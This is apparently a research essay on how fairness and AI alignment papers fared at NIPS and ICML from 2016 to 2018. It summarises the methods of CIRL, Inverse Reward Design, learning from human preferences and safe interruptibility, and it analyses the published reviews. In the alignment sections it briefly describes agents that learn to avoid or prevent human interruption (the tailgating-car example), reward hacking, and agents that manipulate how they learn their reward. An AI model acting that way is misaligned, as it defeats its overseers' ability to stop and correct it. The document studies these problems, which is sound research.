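Several of these theorists were well known before they wrote about fairness, so their reputations may have helped their papers through review. NIPS and ICML hid authors' names from reviewers, but NIPS allowed authors to post preprints before submitting. Its guidance for authors said reviewers should not look for preprints, but that coming across one was not a conflict of interest.

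Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed ICML 2021 reviewers anonymously, and more than a third of respondents said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Far fewer had come across the papers by other means. Reviewers had already seen about 11% of the preprints from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% of those from other institutions.

Preprints of *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and the multicalibration paper were public in 2017, before ICML reviewed the papers, so reviewers could have seen who wrote them. The preprint of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* dates from October 2016, after NIPS had made its decisions, but reviewers could still have guessed who wrote the paper or heard about the work in a talk. The NIPS area chairs, who made the decisions that year, knew who had written every paper.

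The best experiment on the effect of authors' names comes from a different computer science conference, on web search and data mining. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the conference's reviewers into two pools. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company.

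If a famous name had raised the odds of acceptance at NIPS by the same factor, a paper with the average 23% chance would have had a chance of about 33%. About seven in ten of the accepted papers by famous authors would have got in without the advantage. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers and the chairs decided. Reviewers who saw the names also used them in choosing which papers to bid for, so the two groups of reviewers may have differed in how much they liked a paper's topic. Tomkins and colleagues also counted authors as famous only if they had at least three earlier papers at the same conference and 100 papers overall, so a well-known theorist new to a machine learning conference would not have qualified.

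Older studies had mixed results. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Rebecca Blank, published in 1991, in which an economics journal randomly hid the authors' names on some of 1,498 submissions. Authors from top institutions did about equally well either way, while those from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names. In another experiment, Okike and colleagues sent 119 reviewers an invented medical paper attributed to two past presidents of a surgeons' academy, but showed the names to only some of them. Those who saw the names were significantly more favourable.

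More recent evidence comes from ICLR, a large machine learning conference and so a closer comparison to NIPS and ICML. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied ICLR papers with borderline scores from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with the same scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often. The gap was 3.4 percentage points if a preprint had revealed the authors and 0.2 points if not. Because the gap arose in the area chairs' decisions, it is especially relevant to NIPS in 2016.

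Chairs may have noticed real differences in quality that the scores missed. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the papers' later outcomes, including citations, and found no evidence that chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, found a similarly small effect in reviewers' ratings at ICLR 2026. Ratings rose with the standing of the authors' institutions for papers without an early preprint, and slightly more steeply for papers with one. The extra rise was at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. However, authors choose whether to post a preprint, and well-known authors may post their best work.

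We can't tell from these studies whether reputation got a particular fairness paper accepted. They estimate average effects at other venues, mostly in other years, and measure the prestige of institutions more often than the fame of individuals. To apply them to fairness research, we would also need to know which of the theorists' papers NIPS and ICML rejected, and neither conference published its rejections.

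Reviewers may instead have liked the style of the results. NIPS asked them to judge technical quality and novelty, which is easy to do for an exact definition followed by a theorem, whoever wrote it. The author lists fit this explanation fairly well, since 14 of the 20 papers had none of the seven theorists as an author. Many of those 14 also had formal definitions and proofs, including *Counterfactual Fairness* and *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. A respected name also did not always remove doubts, as Hardt and Zemel had found when they proposed a workshop for NIPS 2012.

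But the two explanations are hard to separate, because the theorists with the biggest reputations had earned them by proving theorems of this kind. Their reputations may also have mattered before anyone submitted a paper, by persuading students and colleagues that fairness was a serious mathematical subject. An experiment that hides or reveals the names on finished papers can't detect this earlier effect.

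## How much alignment research reached the main track?

Alignment researchers published at least eight papers in the main tracks of NIPS and ICML between 2016 and 2018. Seven of the eight are about how a system can learn what people want. Most of the work on shutting systems down, or on agents much more capable than those of the time, appeared elsewhere.

### Counting the papers

A paper counts as alignment research here if its authors present it as a way to make a system pursue what people intend, or to keep the system under people's control. Titles were enough to identify fairness papers, but a count by title would miss most alignment papers, whose titles usually name only a method. Looking past the title is a more generous test, so the comparison slightly favours alignment.

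A paper doesn't count as alignment research just because it uses inverse reinforcement learning. For example, *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed in ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2017*, describes a technical method for recovering an expert's reward function from demonstrations.

The best contemporary accounts are by Viktoriya Krakovna, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and had co-founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) lists six papers that bore on long-term safety, two in the main track and four in workshops. *Deep Safety* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), her account of the next conference, covers four papers under "value alignment", all in the main track. Krakovna knew the field well enough to recognise relevant papers even when their titles didn't make the relevance clear, but she also had reason to see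 progress, because her institute had helped to fund two of the papers she described.

| Conference | Alignment papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | At least 1 | Learning a person's goals by working with them |
| NIPS 2017 | At least 4 | Badly written rewards; human preferences; learning across many tasks; interrupting several agents |
| ICML 2018 | At least 1 | A faster way to solve the model from 2016 |
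| NeurIPS 2018 | At least 2 | Preferences combined with demonstrations; the limits of inferring what irrational people want |

These figures are minimums, and the count leaves out ICML 2016 and 2017. It also leaves out the second main-track paper on Krakovna's 2016 list, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in which an agent explores an unknown environment without getting into situations it can't reverse. That paper deals with a safety problem but takes the agent's goal as given. Including it would bring the total for NIPS 2016 to two.

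Five of the 1,248 NIPS papers from 2016 and 2017 (0.4%) were counted as alignment research, less than half the number on fairness. None of the eight papers won a best-paper award.

*Inverse Reward Design* was one of the 40 orals at NeurIPS 2017, according to the conference's page for the paper. Krakovna recalled several talks on long-term safety that year, counting both orals and spotlights. The ICML 2018 paper also had a talk, as did every other paper there.

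### A game in which only the human knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with a robot using inverse reinforcement learning to work out what people want. A robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee will want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The usual methods also assume that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they won't show the robot where the spare beans are.

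The researchers, all at Berkeley, therefore modelled the situation as a game between a human and a robot. At every step both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a<sub>H</sub> and a<sub>R</sub>. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ)

The parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Because they share the same reward, the human benefits from teaching the robot, and the robot benefits from learning, although nobody programmed either behavior.

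Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to a planning problem for a single decision maker, and that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proved that an expert demonstration may not be the best one. In its example, a human wants paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

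Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. A human who thinks only about the first step makes two staples. The robot expects this behaviour from anyone with θ below 0.5, so it concludes that θ is 0.25 on average.

| Human makes | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | θ is 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 46.9 |
| One of each | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |

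The human gives up 0.02 at the first step by making one of each, and gains 4.1 at the second. For any θ, making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each gives 51, so the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

The same thing happened in a simulation of a robot learning to navigate a grid. An expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstration designed to teach visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the teaching demonstrations gave better results on every measure. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be good but imperfect. If it expected perfection, too many different goals would have led to the same demonstration.

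A program played the human in these experiments. The theory also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called clearly infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2018) included an experiment with real people. Participants did better at a shared task with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and most preferred working with the first robot. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both, which suggests that people teach without being asked to.

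### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers more often write a reward function than demonstrate one, and they can't foresee every situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava.

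Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. The features of a route are quantities such as how many squares of grass it crosses. If w lists how much the designer really values each feature, the probability that she writes the reward w̃ is:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

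where φ̃ is the average of the features the robot would encounter in the training environment if it followed w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the probability before the robot sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over all the rewards that the designer could have written.

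The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every reward she could have written. The value of lava therefore doesn't affect exp(β w · φ̃) or Z(w). The robot becomes fairly confident about grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

The robot then plans for the worst case among the likely intentions. If a square of lava might carry a reward of anything from −10 to 10, and each extra square of dirt reduces the reward by 1, the robot will take a detour of up to 19 extra squares to avoid crossing two squares of lava.

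Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The method greatly reduced the number of routes that touched lava, even when the robot received only 50 numbers from each square and had no label for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Inferring the designer's intention from those labels instead of the raw observations made it harder for the robot to work out what it should be uncertain about. The method also reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. In that test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava, and the robot preferred targets that both sensors recognised.

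A drawback is that the robot avoids everything new, so it would also go around an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers hoped that later versions would ask the designer when in doubt. In a 2017 report, Krakovna added that disagreements between sensors might be much harder to spot in a complex environment. At a workshop at the same conference, Ian Goodfellow objected more generally to relying on a system's uncertainty. An adversarial example can make a system arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer, and an advanced agent might come across such examples while searching for high rewards.

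### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't demonstrate or describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this ability to train simulated robots and game-playing agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One reason they gave for the work was concern about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. They also described their setting as a case of the 2016 cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game in which the human may only state preferences.

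In their method, three processes run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in its environment and learns to maximise the reward that a neural network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. The reward model learns to predict the person's choices.

If r̂ is the reward that the model predicts for a moment in a clip, let S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> be the sums of r̂ over the first and second clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

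P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(S<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(S<sub>1</sub>) + exp(S<sub>2</sub>))

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers 73% to about 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise this loss over all the comparisons so far:

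loss = −Σ [μ<sub>1</sub> log P(1 preferred to 2) + μ<sub>2</sub> log P(2 preferred to 1)]

where μ<sub>1</sub> is 1 and μ<sub>2</sub> is 0 if the person chose the first clip, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are ½ if they called it a tie.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same learning algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars.

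The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. The researchers judged these clips themselves, but for most of the standard tasks they had hired contractors, who took three to five seconds to compare each pair. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage.

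When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This is a small example of the failure that worried alignment researchers. Continuing to collect comparisons as the agent improved helped prevent it.

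The conference page's keywords for the paper by Christiano and colleagues cover only its methods and applications: robotics, reinforcement learning, decision and control, game playing, and ranking and preference learning.

### Many tasks and many agents

A person's behaviour in one task is consistent with many reward functions. A driver who parks neatly may care about the neighbouring cars or may just like straight lines. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) therefore let the system watch the same person in a series of tasks. The total reward in each task is:

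Y = θ + R

where R is the known goal of the task, such as parking the car, and θ is an unknown reward that stays the same in every task. It covers things like courtesy to other drivers and respect for the law.

If the system can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. Suppose θ assigns each state a value between −1 and 1, measured against a reference state with a value of 0. The system designs a task in which, in each state, the person can either stay or move to the reference state. If the person stays, the state's value plus the task reward is at least zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so seven demonstrations can estimate them all to within 0.01.

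A system that can't choose its tasks may never learn θ exactly, but it can still learn to behave well. The person corrects it only when its plan is clearly worse than what they would have done. Amin and colleagues proved that the system makes at most on the order of d<sup>2</sup> log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is roughly the number of states and ε is the loss the person will tolerate. This holds for any number of tasks, even if an opponent picks them. Krakovna's summary of the paper wrongly says that no upper bound exists in this case.

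Amin and colleagues wrote that earlier articles on AI safety "mostly discuss broad ethical concerns and possible research directions". Their own paper posed a mathematical problem and gave solutions, a kind of work that NIPS reviewers already knew how to judge.

The fourth NIPS 2017 paper, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), is the exception to the pattern because it is about stopping a system that is already running. A reinforcement learner may learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it, since interruptions reduce its reward. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked out how a single agent could learn as if the interruptions didn't exist. The 2017 paper showed that this isn't enough when several agents learn together.

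The paper's example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, and Adam can no longer safely brake when the road is icy. The cars have in effect learned to prevent Adam from interrupting them.

El Mhamdi and colleagues required that interruptions never stop the agents from exploring, and that they never change what an agent learns from a given experience. If Q<sub>t</sub> is the agents' current estimates of the value of each action, s the state, a the action and θ the probability of interruption, the second condition is:

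P(Q<sub>t+1</sub> | Q<sub>t</sub>, s, a, θ) = P(Q<sub>t+1</sub> | Q<sub>t</sub>, s, a)

Some standard algorithms satisfy this if every agent sees what all the others do. Agents that see only their own actions can fail even in very simple games, because they learn from the others' interrupted behaviour. The remedy is to signal each interruption to them and delete the affected experiences from their training data.

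### What appeared elsewhere

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known alignment paper of the period, never appeared in either main track. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues released it as a preprint in June 2016. It described practical research problems such as side effects and reward hacking, and three of the four alignment papers at NIPS 2017 cite it. Because it set out an agenda and had no new algorithm or theorem, it would have been an unusual submission, and its absence doesn't show that reviewers rejected it.

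Much of the work on shutdown appeared at conferences other than NIPS and ICML. Orseau and Armstrong published *Safely Interruptible Agents* in 2016 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. *The Off-Switch Game* appeared in 2017 at IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. It changes the 2016 Berkeley game so that the human can turn the robot off, and was written by the same four people as the NIPS paper on the original game. Both papers were published in the conferences' peer-reviewed proceedings, not in workshops.

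Other papers appeared in workshops, especially Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at NIPS 2016. According to Krakovna, Smitha Milli and colleagues presented a poster there on the harm that can result from rewarding robots for compliance. Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it, which may give it an incentive to manipulate the learning process. Zachary Lipton and colleagues addressed agents that forget past catastrophes and repeat them.

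The fourth workshop paper on Krakovna's list, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, was about learning from limited feedback and later appeared at ICLR in 2017.

The 2017 Aligned AI workshop covered long-term questions more than Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild had. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions to contracts. Neither can cover every contingency, and both give the other party an incentive to exploit the gaps. Krakovna thought specifying an objective might be harder than writing a contract, because people who sign a contract share some common sense that artificial agents lacked.

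In 2016 Krakovna complained that most safety papers at NIPS were related to inverse reinforcement learning, and hoped for more variety. A year later she wrote that near-term safety, in which she included fairness, was "now mainstream", while long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She also noted that Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of both Berkeley papers, ended his keynote by asking how people could align the values of machines that might become smarter than humans.

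The counts support her cautious version. They don't show whether reviewers rejected work on shutdown and advanced agents or whether researchers chose to send it elsewhere. The Berkeley group's example suggests that having a paper accepted at NIPS didn't stop alignment researchers from using other venues.

### Where alignment research stands now

The human-preferences paper, which was presented as a poster, had a large effect on practice. In 2022, OpenAI used its method to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. OpenAI had people rank the model's answers to the same request, trained a reward model to predict those rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year, and by 2025 learning from comparisons was a standard step in making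 chatbots.

The InstructGPT paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2022. Alignment papers also began to win honours at both conferences. In 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* was a runner-up for NeurIPS's outstanding paper award. It introduced a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In 2024, ICML gave one of its best-paper awards to a study of whether debates between language models help a less informed judge find the right answer.

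NeurIPS also gave safety a clearer place in its programme. Its 2017 keywords included fairness but not safety, while its 2025 call for papers listed both under the social and economic aspects of machine learning.

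## What did the published NIPS reviews say about each kind of paper?

NIPS promised in its *Author / Submission / Reviewer Instructions* (2016) to put the anonymous reviews of all accepted papers online, and it did the same in 2017 and 2018. This comparison draws on 51 of these reviews, covering 14 papers. Eight of the papers, with 32 reviews, are on fairness and include all three from 2016 and five of the nine from 2017. The other six, with 19 reviews, are the five alignment papers counted for those two years and one from 2018. The five 2017 fairness papers are among the better known, so they may not represent the other four.

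NIPS published only about a quarter of its 2016 reviews. It received 13,674 that year, an average of 5.97 per paper according to the University of Tübingen's *The review process for NIPS 2016* (2016). At that rate, about 3,400 were for the 568 accepted papers. The rest stayed private, though NeurIPS later let authors publish the reviews of their rejected papers. The 2016 pages show each reviewer's comments and stated confidence but none of the four scores, and the later pages show only comments. The reviews from 2016 and 2017 include no explanation from an area chair. Shah and colleagues had all the 2016 scores but did not study the comments. ICML published no reviews, so this section leaves out its eight fairness papers from 2018.

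### Did reviewers call the problem important?

Reviewers of Hardt and colleagues' paper on equality of opportunity stressed the importance of the topic most often. Four of the six described unfair prediction as an important or increasingly acute problem. One called it "an incredibly important and foundational problem", because more and more algorithms make decisions that affect people's lives. Another gave the example of hiring, where a model trained on biased human decisions will learn the same bias.

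The other two fairness papers from 2016 prompted few remarks like these. Only one of five reviewers of *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* called its subject important, and only one of six did so for *Fairness in Learning*. Most of those six judged the paper as learning theory and mainly discussed its link to a type of learner that must either answer accurately or admit that it doesn't know. One called this link "a fantastic result", and several hardly mentioned discrimination.

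Most of the 2017 papers fell in between. Two of the three reviewers of *Counterfactual Fairness*, by Kusner and colleagues, stressed importance, as did two of the three reviewers of Pleiss and colleagues' paper on calibration. One reviewer did so for each of three other 2017 papers, *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* and *When Worlds Collide*. The reviews of Hardt and colleagues' paper were therefore unusually warm, even for fairness research.

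Of the 32 fairness reviews, 13 (41%) call the problem important, pressing or in need of study, compared with three of the 19 alignment reviews (16%). If these 16 remarks had been distributed at random over the 51 reviews, alignment papers would have received three or fewer about one time in 17. The real probability is higher because reviewers of the same paper read the same introduction, so their remarks aren't independent. The alignment share would rise to 26% if the count included two reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* who called its topic relevant, one to the NIPS audience and one to the real world.

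### What reviewers thought the alignment papers were about

Researchers wrote the alignment papers partly out of concern about systems that pursue the wrong goals, but reviewers seldom discussed that concern. The four reviewers of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treated it as a model of a human and a robot learning to work together. They touched on the concern only when one reviewer asked for an explanation of the paper's analogy with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. The reviewer thought some readers would not know the story, and also asked why the model was important and which real situations it described.

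None of the three reviewers of the human-preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues mentioned misalignment, though the paper gives it as a reason for the work. One reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, welcomed its "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem". A reviewer of Amin and colleagues' paper on repeated inverse reinforcement learning liked its theory but found its motivating examples "a little too 'strong AI' to be helpful" and wanted a concrete example instead. Strong AI usually means machines with general, human-like intelligence.

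The paper on interrupting several agents, by El Mhamdi and colleagues, was different because its title and central definition were about safety, so reviewers couldn't discuss the paper without discussing safety. One wrote that it addressed an important problem and that its example of self-driving cars showed why the research was needed.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) extended Christiano and colleagues' method by also giving the system examples of good play. No reviewer mentioned safety, but one described the central alignment problem without naming it. The reviewer noticed that the learned reward sometimes rewarded different things than the game's real score did. An agent could then earn a high learned reward without doing what its teacher wanted. The reviewer treated this as a weakness in a reinforcement learning method that the researchers should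 explain.

The way NIPS assigned papers probably encouraged this kind of reading. In 2016, the software matched papers to reviewers by comparing the subject areas that authors and reviewers had chosen and the texts each had written, and it favoured reviewers who had asked to review the paper. There were few alignment researchers, so a paper about learning rewards would mostly have gone to specialists in reinforcement learning or robotics.

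Shah and colleagues mapped which reviewers at NIPS 2015 had reviewed the same papers, and found a cluster with few links to everyone else. It contained 50 of the 78 reviewers whose main subject was reinforcement learning. They warned that such isolation could add noise or bias to decisions, but they found no separate cluster in 2016, when NIPS accepted the cooperative game paper.

Fairness papers apparently had no subject label in 2016 either, but some still got reviewers who knew the field. Two of the six reviewers of Hardt and colleagues' paper called themselves experts. One of them recommended a paper by Zafar and colleagues from the 2015 FAT/ML workshop, so at least one main-track reviewer was reading workshop papers by then. All four reviewers of the cooperative game paper chose the middle level of confidence rather than expert, meaning that they had read everything and understood it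 reasonably well.

### Did they find the work new?

Reviewers liked the originality of Hardt and colleagues' definition. One thought it was so simple that it seemed obvious in retrospect, and took that as a sign of an excellent idea. An expert pointed out that ProPublica's COMPAS story and earlier work by Barocas and Selbst had implied something similar, but agreed that nobody had turned it into an explicit measure.

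Reviewers were more critical of other fairness papers. One reviewer of the word-embeddings paper found its mathematics too simple and wrote that it did "not appear to be appropriate for NIPS". Three reviewers of the bandit paper complained that it overlapped with a companion submission, and two suggested combining the papers. Joseph and colleagues seem to have taken the advice, since the published version covers the subjects of both. A reviewer of *When Worlds Collide* called its contribution incremental. A reviewer of Pleiss and colleagues' paper was not very surprised by its impossibility results, because Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved something similar.

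Among the alignment papers, the human-preferences paper received the harshest comments on novelty. One reviewer dismissed it as a trivial extension of existing methods to larger problems. Another hesitated to accept it because its main advance seemed to be applying neural networks to a known technique. Three of the four reviewers of the cooperative-game paper found its theory straightforward or shallow, or doubted that it was new. Reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* and the repeated-learning paper welcomed both for posing new problems.

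In the table, a contribution counts as slight if the reviewer called it simple, shallow, incremental, unsurprising or too close to another paper. Another reader might classify a few of the reviews differently.

| Paper | Reviews | Problem important | Contribution slight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness** | | | |
| *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| *Man Is to Computer Programmer…* | 5 | 1 | 2 |
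| *Fairness in Learning* | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| *Counterfactual Fairness* | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| *Avoiding Discrimination…* | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| *From Parity to Preference-based Notions…* | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| *When Worlds Collide* | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| *On Fairness and Calibration* | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All fairness papers | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| **Alignment** | | | |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 3 | 1 | 2 |
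| *Inverse Reward Design* | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility…* | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| *Reward learning… in Atari* | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All alignment papers | 19 | 3 | 5 |

Reviewers called the contribution slight in 28% of fairness reviews and 26% of alignment reviews. Only accepted papers have public reviews, so the similar rates don't show that reviewers applied the same standard to both fields.

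The published reviews cover only accepted papers, so we can't tell from their rates of technical complaint whether reviewers held fairness and alignment papers to the same standard. Suppose the papers submitted in each field are spread evenly over five levels of technical quality. Reviewers care more about fairness, so they accept fairness papers from level 3 upwards but alignment papers only from level 4. NIPS then accepts 60% of the fairness papers, with an average quality of 4, and 40% of the alignment papers, with an average of 4.5. The published reviews would contain fewer technical complaints about alignment papers, even though reviewers had been stricter with them. Similar rates of complaint could come from equal standards, or from unequal standards applied to submissions of unequal quality. We would need the reviews of the rejected papers to tell which.

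### What flaws did they name?

Reviewers in both fields complained about unclear writing and limited experiments. The reviewer who recommended Hardt and colleagues' paper for an oral presentation still struggled with the proofs and could not understand one of the figures. A reviewer of *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* objected that it had no experiments, even on synthetic data. Reviewers of *Counterfactual Fairness* asked what would happen if its causal assumptions were wrong, and whether a much simpler calculation would work as well.

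Reviewers of fairness papers also argued about what the definitions should be. Two of Hardt and colleagues' reviewers objected that the recorded outcomes could themselves be unfair. A third was uneasy about levelling down, because equalized odds would forbid the full use of a predictor that was perfect for only some groups. Reviewers therefore raised at least two of the main objections to the paper before it was published.

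Other fairness reviewers tested the definitions with examples of their own. One asked whether the preference-based definition could stop a classifier from discriminating by inferring gender from other features, such as height. A reviewer of *Counterfactual Fairness* asked how the causal approach would deal with a case where a lender treats women fairly, but their businesses fail more often because customers discriminate against women.

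The cooperative game paper drew the most serious technical criticism. One reviewer thought the proof of its first theorem was either wrong or too unclear to check, and that another proof was not mathematically sound. A second reviewer found it strange that the human and the robot both know the probabilities of different goals, when the human simply has a goal. A third wanted an experiment with real data.

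The main criticism of *Inverse Reward Design* was about notation. Its formula for inferring which reward the designer meant includes a sum over all the rewards she could have written. A reviewer expected a sum over all the rewards she could have meant, and suspected a fundamental confusion in the paper. The full calculation needs both sums, but the sum over intended rewards is the same for every possible intention, so a formula for relative probabilities can omit it. After the researchers explained their notation, the reviewer understood the method much better and changed the score. Another reviewer accepted the simulated maps as illustrations but wanted a test on a real problem with a reward written by a person.

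In some of the human-preferences paper's tests, a program that knew the true reward answered the comparisons in place of a person. Two reviewers found it odd that the resulting agent sometimes did better than one trained directly on that reward. One argued that this should be impossible, since comparisons contain less information than the reward, and was not satisfied with the explanation that the learned reward was smoother. The other suggested that people judge how promising a situation is as well as its immediate reward, so their answers could guide an agent towards later rewards. This might explain good results with human answers, but it applies less obviously to a program that only adds up the true reward.

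Reviewers of the interruption paper were mostly concerned with its scope. The theory covers agents that store a separate value for every situation, while most practical systems have to estimate values with something like a neural network. One reviewer also questioned the remedy, in which agents signal their interruptions to each other, because cars from different manufacturers might not share that information unless a common standard required it.

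### Did importance outweigh the flaws?

One reviewer of the equality-of-opportunity paper still considered its assumption of unbiased outcomes "a major flaw" after reading the rebuttal, but expected the paper to inspire discussion and research and judged it a good contribution. This reviewer had the lowest level of confidence. Another reviewer, an expert, liked the ideas but was "a little torn" because Hardt and colleagues had not compared their method with other ways of making classifiers fair.

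The later fairness reviewers were similarly willing to accept imperfect papers, but they were less excited. One reviewer of *Counterfactual Fairness* gave it a "weak accept", weighing its importance against its lack of polish. Another thought the definition was valuable, the algorithm less so and the experiments least of all, but that together they were enough for acceptance. A reviewer of the preference-based paper wrote that its contribution to core computer science was "not huge" but did not mind, because the paper brought a well-understood idea from economics to a poorly understood part of machine learning.

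Reviewers sometimes made the same allowance for alignment. The enthusiastic reviewer of the human-preferences paper acknowledged that it had little theory and no guarantees, but recommended it for its important problem, interesting approach and promising experiments. A reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* wanted better experiments but recommended acceptance because the paper was novel and thought-provoking and addressed an important problem. In these cases, the reviewers already considered the problem important. No reviewer said this about the cooperative game, and one wrote that its value depended mainly on how realistic or important the model was.

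NIPS accepted the cooperative game paper even though none of its four reviewers recommended acceptance in their published comments. It also accepted the human-preferences paper, though two of its three reviewers found little new in it. No fairness paper in the sample had such unfavorable reviews overall. These two cases suggest that alignment papers didn't need unusually enthusiastic reviewers to get in, but we don't know how many similar papers NIPS rejected. The unpublished scores may also have been more favorable than the comments.

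Mixed reviews were normal for accepted papers. Shah and colleagues repeatedly resampled each 2016 paper's reviews at random, and many papers accepted as posters were accepted in only about half of the resamplings. For 32% of all submissions, at least one reviewer reported a "fatal flaw". Reviewers changed fewer than one in ten of their scores after the authors' rebuttals. In the sample of 51, the only two reviewers who reported changing their scores had reviewed alignment papers, *Inverse Reward Design* and the 2018 Atari paper. The Atari paper's reviewer had been unconvinced by tests in which a program stood in for the human, but decided to give more weight to the paper's writing and scholarship.

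The area chair for a later fairness paper wrote in a published summary that the reviewers had agreed to accept it despite weak experiments and a weak technical contribution (NeurIPS, 2019). They thought its ideas were more interesting and potentially more significant than those of most papers, and one said it had already changed how they thought about parts of the subject. NIPS didn't publish such summaries for the 2016 and 2017 papers, so we can't tell whether its chairs made similar allowances for the cooperative game paper.

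## Was fairness research easier for reviewers to accept, and why?

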